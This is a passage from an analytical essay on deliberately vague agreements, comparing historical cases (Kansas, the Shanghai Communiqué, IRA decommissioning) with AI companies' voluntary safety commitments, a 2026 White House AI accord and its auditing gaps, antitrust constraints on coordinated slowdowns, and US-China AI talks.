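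Douglas had also quarrelled with President James Buchanan, a fellow Democrat, over Kansas. Proslavery delegates at Lecompton had drafted a state constitution that most residents opposed. Buchanan backed it, Douglas called it a mockery of popular sovereignty, and Congress rejected it. Kansas joined the Union as a free state in January 1861. Childers remarks that popular sovereignty worked there in a sense, since the antislavery majority eventually got its way. By then southern leaders were demanding that Congress pass laws protecting slavery in the territories.

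The Democratic Party split over that demand in 1860. Douglas's supporters proposed deferring the question again, with a platform that acknowledged the disagreement about territorial legislatures and promised to abide by the Supreme Court's decisions. Many southern delegates walked out of the convention. The two factions nominated separate candidates, Lincoln won the presidency, and southern states began to secede.

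Historians disagree about whether *Dred Scott* or Lecompton did more to break the party. The legal scholar Mark Graber calls the ruling a centrist decision that helped hold northern and southern Democrats together, and blames Buchanan's insistence on Lecompton for the split. Weinberg (2007), in *Dred Scott and the Crisis of 1860*, replies that the ruling provoked fury in the North and had become the basis of southern policy by 1860. The southern demand for federal protection supports her, since southerners treated the ruling as the minimum the party should accept. Neither historian blames the war on the Act's loose wording, which seemed to promise Kansas to each side. The North and South were fighting about slavery and political power, and a clearer Act might have failed in Congress or started the same fight sooner.

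### "Acknowledges": the Shanghai Communiqué

When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, the two governments had no diplomatic relations, mainly because of Taiwan. The Communists had won the Chinese civil war in 1949 and claimed the island, but the defeated Nationalists still governed it and claimed to be the rightful government of all China. The United States recognised the Nationalists and had a treaty to defend them.

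Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, and Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, negotiated a communiqué in which each side stated its position in its own words. In it, China declares that Taiwan is a Chinese province and that its "liberation" is an internal affair. The United States "acknowledges" that all Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it. The United States also says that it "does not challenge that position" and has an interest in a peaceful settlement "by the Chinese themselves".

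Beijing treats this as American acceptance that Taiwan is part of China. Washington says it noted what the Chinese believed without agreeing or disagreeing. The gap widened in 1979, when they established diplomatic relations and issued a second communiqué. The English text again used "acknowledges", but the Chinese text replaced the fairly neutral *renshi dao* of 1972, roughly "is aware", with *chengren*, which usually means "recognises" or "admits". Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told the Senate that the United States regarded the English text as binding. The two texts differed much as the two language versions of Resolution 242 had, and again each side kept the version it preferred.

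Taiwan's status was left for "the Chinese themselves" to settle, with no procedure or date. Until they did, Taiwan would go on governing itself. The United States also said that it would eventually withdraw its forces from the island and would reduce them as tension in the area fell. This was supposed to shift the situation slowly in China's favour, but the pace depended on how the United States judged the tension.

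The two governments later dealt with arms sales in much the same way. After the United States switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for supplying Taiwan with weapons for its defence. China objected. In a third communiqué in 1982, the United States said that it intended to reduce its sales gradually, "leading, over a period of time, to a final resolution". President Ronald Reagan privately assured Taiwan that he had not agreed to set a date for ending the sales or to consult Beijing about them. The sales have continued for more than forty years.

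The arrangement has lasted partly because all three governments could accept the default. Taiwan kept its self-government. China gained diplomatic recognition and trade, and its leaders could keep saying unification would come. The United States had relations with Beijing and kept its unofficial ties with Taiwan. In 1972 Washington and Beijing also shared a fear of the Soviet Union, which made the quarrel over Taiwan seem less important to both.

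Forcing the question was also riskier over Taiwan than it had been over slavery in Congress. Adams needed only a petition to reopen the subject, but China would have had to risk a war with the United States, and Taiwan would have had to risk an invasion by declaring independence. The closest test came in 1995 and 1996. After the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university, China fired missiles into the sea near the island, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. All the governments then de-escalated without settling the question.

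The effect of the wording is hard to separate from that of military power. For much of this period China probably could not have invaded successfully, so the peace might have held even with a clumsier text. The wording seems to have mattered more for relations between Washington and Beijing. The two governments could hardly have established relations while either demanded that the other adopt its view of Taiwan.

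The people of Taiwan had no part in writing the 1972 communiqué. Its description of what "all Chinese" believed suited both the Communists and the Nationalists, but Taiwan was under martial law and residents who favoured independence could not safely say so. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that State Department officials objected to the phrase because some people on the island did not hold that view. Taiwan has since become a democracy, and in surveys by National Chengchi University in Taipei, around six in ten residents now call themselves Taiwanese rather than Chinese or both. The American sentence has become a poor description of opinion in Taiwan.

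China's military power has also grown, and governments have been contesting the diplomatic wording on Taiwan's status. In February 2025 the State Department removed from its website a sentence saying that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence, and Beijing demanded that it restore the sentence. The next month Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, described China as a "foreign hostile force". The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, wanted President Trump to say that the United States "opposes" independence. The change would matter because a government that merely "does not support" independence could still accept it if the parties agreed to it.

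In December 2025 Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth more than $11 billion, and China held live-fire exercises around the island at the end of the month. In February 2026 Trump told reporters that he was discussing arms sales to Taiwan with Xi, which cast doubt on one of Reagan's assurances. The change on the State Department's website had moved American wording away from Beijing's position, while Trump's remark seemed to move it closer. Movement in either direction makes it harder for Beijing and Taipei to believe that the question is still open on the old terms.

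### The IRA's weapons and the Good Friday Agreement

After some thirty years of violence, the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 created a government in Northern Ireland shared by unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had stopped its campaign against British rule but kept its weapons. Its political ally, Sinn Féin, would win enough votes for seats in the new government. David Trimble, who led the Ulster Unionist Party, could not easily persuade his supporters to share power with Sinn Féin while the IRA remained armed.

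The parties promised "to use any influence they may have" to get all paramilitary weapons decommissioned within two years of the referendums on the Agreement and "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement". Voters approved the Agreement on 22 May 1998, so the target date was 22 May 2000.

Unionists treated the target as a deadline and expected the IRA to start at once. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, encouraged them by giving Trimble a letter on the day of the Agreement saying that, in the government's view, decommissioning should begin straight away. Sinn Féin answered that the letter was not part of the Agreement. It argued that it had promised only to use its influence, that the IRA had not signed anything, and that the "overall settlement" included police reform and the removal of British military bases. Unionists summed up their position as "no guns, no government",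 but the Agreement did not make disarmament a condition of taking office.

An independent commission under a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, was to oversee and verify the disarmament but had no power to order it. The Assembly could vote to exclude a party from government, but only with support from both communities, and nationalists were unlikely to give it. In effect, the IRA would decide when to disarm, and it would keep its weapons by default.

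Meanwhile the British government was releasing paramilitary prisoners on a separate two-year timetable. It could do this on its own authority, and by the summer of 2000 it had freed more than 400. Unionists therefore saw the government keep a painful promise on time while the promise they cared about most went unfulfilled.

Trimble at first refused to form a government with Sinn Féin, and ministers took office only in December 1999. He expected disarmament to follow quickly. When it didn't, the British government suspended the new institutions in February 2000 to keep his resignation from bringing them down. It restored them at the end of May, after the IRA promised to put its weapons "completely and verifiably beyond use" and agreed to let two foreign statesmen inspect some of its arms dumps. The original target for disarmament had passed by then, and the governments set a new one of June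 2001, which the IRA also missed.

Trimble resigned as first minister in July 2001. The British government then twice suspended the institutions for a day, because each suspension gave the parties another six weeks to elect a replacement. The IRA began destroying its weapons that October. Many observers connect the timing with the attacks of 11 September, which had made Americans much less tolerant of armed groups, but Trimble's resignation had also put the whole government at risk. A year later, police investigating an alleged IRA spy ring raided Sinn Féin's offices in the parliament building at Stormont. The British government then suspended the institutions for a fourth time, until May 2007.

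Before the IRA finished disarming, Sinn Féin and Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the Agreement, overtook their more moderate rivals in the election of November 2003. In December 2004 thieves stole £26 million from a Belfast bank, and the police blamed the IRA. The next month IRA members were involved in the killing of a Catholic man, Robert McCartney, outside a Belfast pub. Both crimes damaged Sinn Féin, including among its American supporters. In July 2005 the IRA ordered an end to its armed campaign, and on 26 September de Chastelain reported that it had put all its weapons beyond use, with two clergymen as witnesses. Paisley complained that there were no photographs, but he entered government with Sinn Féin in 2007, after it had agreed to support the police.

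People still disagree about whether the loose wording saved the peace or prolonged the crisis. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, partly supports both views in his memoir *Great Hatred, Little Room*. He thinks the ambiguity was indispensable in 1998, because Trimble and the Sinn Féin leader, Gerry Adams, could not both have signed a clear clause, but that it later became destructive, because each side believed the other was breaking its word. Blair said in October 2002 that the IRA could not remain half in and half out of the process.

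Seamus Mallon, the moderate nationalist who served as Trimble's deputy first minister, was much more critical. He believed the governments had rewarded republicans for keeping their weapons, at the expense of parties like his own that had never had any. He recalled Blair telling him that the trouble with his party was that it had no guns.

Defenders of the Agreement reply that Adams needed time to persuade the IRA, and that demanding immediate disarmament could have split it and sent more members back to violence. This is plausible, since a smaller group did break away and killed 29 people at Omagh in August 1998. The main IRA ceasefire survived every suspension of the new government, so the quarrel did more damage to the government than to the peace.

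Although the ambiguity may well have been necessary to get the Agreement signed, the seven-year delay in disarming was probably longer than Adams needed. The IRA made its largest concessions after Trimble suspended his cooperation or outside events made its weapons a political burden, which suggests that it had little reason to hurry while the delay suited it.

### Comparing the cases

The American case appears twice in this table because the gag rule and the Kansas-Nebraska Act deferred different questions.

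| Deferral | Who was to decide | Default | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gag rule, 1836 | Nobody | Slavery continued in the District of Columbia | Stricter versions lost northern votes, and newly elected members repealed it |
| Kansas-Nebraska Act, 1854 | The settlers, at a disputed time | Slaveholders could enter | Rival settlers fought for control, and the losing side rejected the Supreme Court's answer |
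| Shanghai Communiqué, 1972 | "The Chinese themselves" | Taiwan governed itself | A tolerable default and the risk of war have preserved it so far |
| Good Friday Agreement, 1998 | In practice, the IRA | The IRA kept its weapons | Political pressure led the IRA to disarm five years after the target |

In both American deferrals, opponents could easily force a decision by sending a petition or a group of settlers. Forcing a decision over Taiwan could have started a war. Northern Ireland was in between, because Trimble could bring down the government by resigning, but London could suspend the institutions and run the region itself while the parties kept talking.

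The cases are much less useful for estimating how often deferral works, because people remember them for ending in disaster, coming close to it or lasting unusually long. If negotiators deferred 100 disputes, of which 90 faded and 10 caused a crisis, a historian who studied the ten most famous might find eight crises and conclude that deferral fails 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The constitutional clauses that Ginsburg and Dixon counted must include many that never became famous. The selection can also make deferral look better than it is, because people forget vague agreements that everyone ignored as easily as those that worked. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to start with a list of agreements compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out, and include negotiations that failed because the parties refused to leave anything open.

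## What have rival AI companies left vague or unsaid?

Rival AI companies have been signing common safety texts only since 2023, so it is too early to know what will become of the questions they deferred. But readers can already check each text for what it leaves undecided, who will decide it, by when, and what the companies may do until then.

### Seoul: each company sets its own threshold

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later, including the chip maker Nvidia. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The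 companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The force of that last promise depends on where the threshold lies, which the text left open. Companies were to set their own thresholds after taking advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". This resembles a delegation clause with a deadline, except that each company sets the threshold that will constrain it. The commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline and no limit on how high a threshold may be. They also let a company change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

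OpenAI and Anthropic published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in early February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it that August. In December 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks: these seven, plus Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and Nvidia. Eight signatories, including France's Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, were not on the list.

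The companies that published chose different kinds of threshold. Magic, a small American company that builds programming tools, said it would begin full testing for dangerous capabilities once its models answered half the questions correctly on a public coding test. South Korea's Naver planned to reassess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold. In its August 2025 framework, xAI required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted requests. OpenAI and Anthropic described dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tested for them.

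Even for that one danger, the frameworks of early 2025 used different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* used the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for whether a model would give a novice meaningful help. Amazon's baseline was other publicly available research or tools. Meta reserved its most serious category, at which it would stop development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack.

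Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 2 per cent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 10 per cent chance with a model that a rival already sells, and a 12 per cent chance with a new model. The new model adds 10 percentage points by OpenAI's baseline, but only 2 by Amazon's if the rival's model counts as a public tool. It might not meet Meta's threshold, because the rival's model already makes the attack possible. Whenever a competitor releases a dangerous model, new models can more easily stay under Amazon's and Meta's thresholds.

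### Clauses that depend on a rival's conduct

Some companies have made that dependence explicit. OpenAI's April 2025 framework said that if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's looser framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's scaling policy has also tied some of the company's restraint to what competitors do.

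There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company may protect nobody by withholding the same help, and it loses customers to the less careful firm. A company might also refuse to publish any strict rule if it could never relax the rule when no other company followed it.

One careless developer can trigger the clause for everyone else. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, Alder and Birch both score 9, and a third company releases a comparable model that scores 4. Alder and Birch could each drop to 5 and still be more protective than the third company. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent such a drop, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

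In practice, nobody has a 0-to-10 scale for comparing safeguards. "Comparable safeguards" would be hard to define even if every company measured the same thing, and the Seoul commitments let each choose its own measure. An outsider would struggle to compare xAI's rate of answered requests with OpenAI's description of a dangerous ability and decide which company was more protective. Until a company invokes its clause, its own safeguards stay in place, so the default is fairly safe. But the company that would benefit from invoking the clause also decides whether the rival's conduct justifies it.

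### What did they mean by "pace"?

In September 2026 the leaders of several companies seemed close to supporting a common limit. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support.

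Anthropic and OpenAI promised only to admit evaluators. Altman's pledge and Musk's three-word statement included no rate of progress, no way to measure one, and no event that would require a company to slow down. The two texts that the companies have since agreed with the White House don't include any of these either.

To "pace" something can mean to slow it down or only to keep its speed under control. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes Amodei's position as a pledge to slow cutting-edge development, and reports that President Trump rebuked him for it on social media. But an executive who thought progress was already under control could also have said that the industry must pace itself.

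Two companies that want to slow down could still disagree about how to measure speed. Suppose Alder releases one model a year and trains each with four times as much computing power as the last. Birch releases four models a year and increases the computing power by 30 per cent each time, or about 2.9 times over the year. A limit of two releases a year would constrain only Birch, while a rule against more than tripling computing power in a year would constrain only Alder. Both companies could sincerely endorse "pacing the frontier" and still each propose the limit that slows only the other.

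The executives still sounded different from one another when they met reporters outside the White House on 29 September. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said developers were "moving together as one" and that innovation did not conflict with safety. Duball also reports that Amodei said the technology had "very real risks" and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion.

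### The White House Accord

Amodei and Huang had just signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, subtitled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The other company signatories were Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Trump also signed it and posted the single page on Truth Social. The American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also hosts the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had accepted the Seoul commitments.

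The federal government had not yet defined the term in the title. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order issued the same day directed the government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where legally possible and to propose a definition within 60 days.

The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full:

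1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers want, during training and deployment. They cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and should stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
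3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The accord's third and fourth layers go further than the Seoul commitments, which mentioned outside evaluators only "as appropriate". But the accord has no threshold of intolerable risk and no promise to hold back a model that exceeds one. All six companies had already made that promise by accepting the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia accepted them some time after the summit, and the accord does not cancel it.

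### "Should", "committed" and "will"

The accord introduces its four layers with the words "we believe each company should implement". Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects to "believe" and "should". Its author negotiated agreements with companies for CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and says any government lawyer would strike those words because nobody could prove them false. A company that never hired an auditor could still truthfully say it believed companies should. The article contrasts this wording with the end of the accord, which says the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

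The contrast is real, but the criticism does not account for the signatories' statement, quoted in CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, that the controls and audits are critical and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" most naturally refers to carrying out the four layers. A company that still had no auditor after several years could hardly claim to have kept that commitment, although the accord set no deadline.

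The promise to meet is also weaker than the word "will" suggests. The companies have to hold meetings for the purpose of establishing standards, but they don't have to establish any. If they met ten times and agreed on nothing, Alder could complain that Birch had been obstructive, but both would have done what the sentence requires. The accord is therefore closer to "may decide" than to "shall decide". It also has no voting rule, so one company may be able to block a standard that the other five want.

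The accord leaves another question to lawmakers in even softer terms, saying that "it may make sense to codify" the four layers in future, which does not oblige Congress to consider anything. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, called consensus "elusive" and said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The signatories had good reason to expect that Congress would not legislate on the question. Eastland reports that Trump told reporters the accord was "almost like a constitution", but when a constitution leaves a question to legislation, the legislature usually has to pass some laws on it.

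### What would the auditor check?

In the third layer, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore find that a weak control operates as intended.

Suppose Birch adopts a control under which its staff test every new model for hacking ability and send the result to the chief executive. The staff report that the next model is very good at hacking, and the chief executive releases it anyway. An auditor could honestly certify that the control had operated as intended. Alder might reply that dangerous hacking ability is an "issue" and that companies are expected to remedy issues under the accord. But the accord does not define an issue or require companies to remedy one before release, so Birch could release the model and promise to keep working on it. The auditor has no power to stop the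 release, which is what Alder and Birch disagreed about in the first place.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different occupations. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, explains that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance professionals have experience examining governance, internal controls and evidence. She argues that both are necessary and neither is automatically qualified to assess everything. Because the accord accepts either, one company can comply by hiring accountants to inspect its paperwork and another by having specialists attack its model.

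The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, agrees to examine only some of them, and then issues a favourable report. Customers could mistake the limited report for an endorsement of the whole system. The accord neither prohibits this arrangement nor requires its disclosure. It also does not specify how much access the developer must give the auditor, and an auditor who sees only a summary of the test results cannot tell whether the tests were any good.

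The accord also establishes no common auditor or single way of testing models, according to Business Standard. Two companies could run different tests for the same danger and both report success, much as they could set different thresholds under the Seoul commitments.

The accord also doesn't require companies to publish anything from their audits. It says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the public may know only that a report exists.

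The accord has no penalties either. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it also names no federal agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification. The 2023 White House commitments had a similar gap. They called for outside oversight but, as the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time, didn't detail who would audit the technology.

### Critics and defenders

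Some critics reject self-regulation altogether. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren calling it "a recipe for disaster". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Defining "auditor" precisely would not have made the accord acceptable to these critics, because the companies would still have been policing themselves.

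The former CFIUS negotiator applies a more specific test. By law, an agreement that CFIUS uses to reduce a security risk must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord clearly fails this test, although the comparison is a little unfair. Companies have a strong reason to accept CFIUS's terms because it has legal authority over the foreign investments it reviews. The White House was asking for voluntary promises, and the companies could have refused stricter ones with little consequence.

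Other critics accept audits and want rules for auditors. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and independent quality checks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules, arguing that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Both these critics have a commercial interest in the issue. Desai runs Schellman, which provides accredited AI assurance, and discloses this at the top of her article. Strict qualifications would probably bring business to established firms and keep out cheaper competitors. She acknowledges part of the problem, warning that an expensive process could exclude small developers. Readers can check her main claim, that the accord does not define independence, by reading the accord. Her interest matters more when she recommends a remedy.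 Accreditation would help only if the accredited firms could judge advanced AI models, and experience with financial or privacy audits does not establish that they can.

The accord's defenders mostly present it as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a post in which he called it a significant step that the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of audits and reviews.

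National Law Review argues more convincingly that managers should not be the only people judging whether their own controls work, a principle that banks and other businesses already accept. It also points out that AI companies know things about their models that regulators do not, and that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. These are good reasons not to write a test method into a one-page accord, but much weaker reasons for leaving out a definition of independence, because whether an auditor has a financial stake in the result does not depend on how AI models work.

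Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters that the models are so complex that it would be very hard for an outsider to get into them. If so, the accord's external auditor would have the same trouble.

The vagueness about evaluators may also have been needed to get the president's signature. Eastland reports that officials in the Trump administration had distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate advanced models. Many evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, attended the lunch at which the accord took shape and had earlier dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A clause naming acceptable evaluators would have reopened that dispute. One side could read "auditor or evaluator" as meaning safety researchers,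 and the other as meaning an accounting firm. No participant has said this was the purpose, so this explanation is inferred from the politics.

The accord did at least commit the administration to the principle of outside assessment, which Eastland treats as a real change of position. It changed less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised before the meeting to use independent evaluators. All the signatories gained good publicity five weeks before elections, just after a Quinnipiac University poll found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI. In the earlier formula, the publicity raises *V*, the value of having an agreement, without bringing anyone closer to a standard.

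### What the December meeting settled

The accord was given deadlines on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for implementing internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it was to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

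These dates make the accord much easier to check. Before December, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one. From 1 January, a journalist could ask whether the company had hired one, and it would look bad if it refused to answer.

Some of the promises are firmer than others. A company has to hire its auditor by the deadline, but its board committee only has to "aim" to meet, so a company whose committee had not met by February could say that it had tried to schedule a meeting. The companies' promise for December is only to announce a process for the controls, and Birch could keep it with a press release describing how it planned to write them.

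The auditor is also due a month before the minimum standards, so it may have nothing to audit against when it arrives. This order may be practical, since hiring takes time and an experienced auditor could help the company write sensible standards. But the reported statement does not prohibit the auditor from giving that help, and an auditor that did so would later be assessing its own advice, which is the conflict of interest Desai warned about in November.

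The statement also changed some of the accord's wording, perhaps by accident. In September the auditor's task was to assess whether controls worked, but in December it was to "monitor model safety", which is much broader. Under the September wording, an auditor could approve Birch's reporting procedure without mentioning the dangerous model. An auditor responsible for model safety could hardly ignore the model. If a company hired an auditor to inspect only its procedures, it could justify this by citing the accord, while a critic could object by citing the White House's later statement.

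The December statement also has looser wording on break-ins. The September accord refers to models that hack or access systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement refers to access in "unexpected" ways. If tests show that a model often breaks into other computers, its developer may come to expect this without ever intending it. The September wording would cover the next break-in, but the December wording might not. "Unintended" is also unclear, because neither text identifies whose intentions count. If a customer orders a model to break into a competitor's network, the customer intends the break-in but the developer presumably does not.

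The December statement left the auditor's independence, the method of testing, publication and penalties as open as before. The "minimum" standards are internal to each company, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. A committee of each company's board reviews whether the company has complied. The meetings meant to establish common standards still had no reported deadline for doing so.

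| Text | What is undecided | Who will decide | By when | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Which risks are intolerable | Each company, for itself | February 2025, with later changes allowed | Each company follows its own framework, if it has one |
| "Pace the frontier" | How to measure progress and how fast is too fast | Nobody named | No date | Each company chooses its own speed |
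| Accord as signed | What common standards the controls and audits must meet | The participating companies | No date | Each company relies on its own controls and releases its own models |
| Accord after 3 December | What the minimum standards for controls will contain | Each company, for itself | 31 January 2027 | Each company still decides on its own releases |

### Why antitrust law encourages silence

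The companies may have avoided the subject of delaying new models together partly because an explicit agreement to do so could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds almost automatically, including plain agreements to fix prices or limit output. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that neither would release a new model before June, a prosecutor could call that a limit on output. Customers could sue for three times their losses.

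Safety is not necessarily a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the policy of the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". AI companies that agreed to delay their models could expect a court to ask whether their safety argument differed from the engineers'.

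An earlier case, from 1969, involved timing more directly. The Justice Department accused the large American car manufacturers of conspiring to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. The carmakers were accused of delaying a safeguard, whereas AI companies would be delaying a product that might be dangerous, which should count in their favour. But the case shows that the government may treat an agreement about when to introduce a technology as an antitrust matter.

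Agreeing on standards is safer but still carries some antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards body's meeting with new members to stop it from approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court observed that agreeing on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Courts generally tolerate such agreements because standards have large benefits, but they expect procedures that keep members with commercial interests from biasing the result. Six large AI companies meeting privately to set standards might face the same suspicion, especially if the standards favored their own products and burdened smaller rivals.

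Trump's signature would not necessarily protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave the companies no immunity without authority from Congress. Companies also have less official guidance since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

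This legal risk fits how the executives discussed pace. Each company can decide on its own to admit evaluators or delay a model, and another can decide to do the same. Courts do not treat parallel conduct alone as proof of an agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. Neither announced an agreement about release dates. Even public statements can create legal risk if they amount to an invitation to collude, so a company's lawyers would probably prefer "we need to pace the frontier" to "we will wait until June if you will".

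The companies could avoid much of the antitrust problem by asking the government to impose a delay by law. The Sherman Act does not prevent competitors from lobbying together for regulation, and obeying a statute is different from agreeing with a rival. The accord's remark about codifying its measures is therefore more important than it looks, because legislation may be the safest way for the companies to accept a common limit on release.

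Antitrust law explains much less about the rest of the accord. Defining "independent auditor" would not limit any company's output, and if someone challenged the definition, courts would probably weigh its benefits against its harms. Even without an agreement, any of the six companies could name its auditor, explain how it chose the firm, and commit to publishing the auditor's findings.

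## What have rival states left vague or unsaid about AI?

Antitrust law does not stop governments from agreeing to slow AI development, but the United States and China have promised each other even less than the American companies have promised the public. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks about AI and to open a channel for incidents, but did not define "incident". The American treasury secretary said their leaders agreed in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but neither government published the agreement. More than 120 states have spent over a decade at the United Nations discussing what human control of a weapon means.

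### One dialogue with two names

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late that night, and Beijing published its own list of results on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI clauses from both.

| Point | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
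| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The wording is so similar that officials probably drafted it together. The dates are compatible, since Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry expected the next session before the end of November.

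The technology's name was more awkward because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". According to the American fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes Trump as writing that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It replied that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", and went on calling the technology artificial intelligence. The reply works much as "acknowledges" did in the Shanghai Communiqué, because China took note of the American term without adopting it.

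So far the difference is only in name, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general. But Trump has ordered an official definition, which could follow researchers' long-standing use of the word for systems that far surpass humans at almost everything. The United States would then not count a fault in an ordinary targeting program as an SI incident, even though China would count it as an AI incident.

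### What are the talks for?

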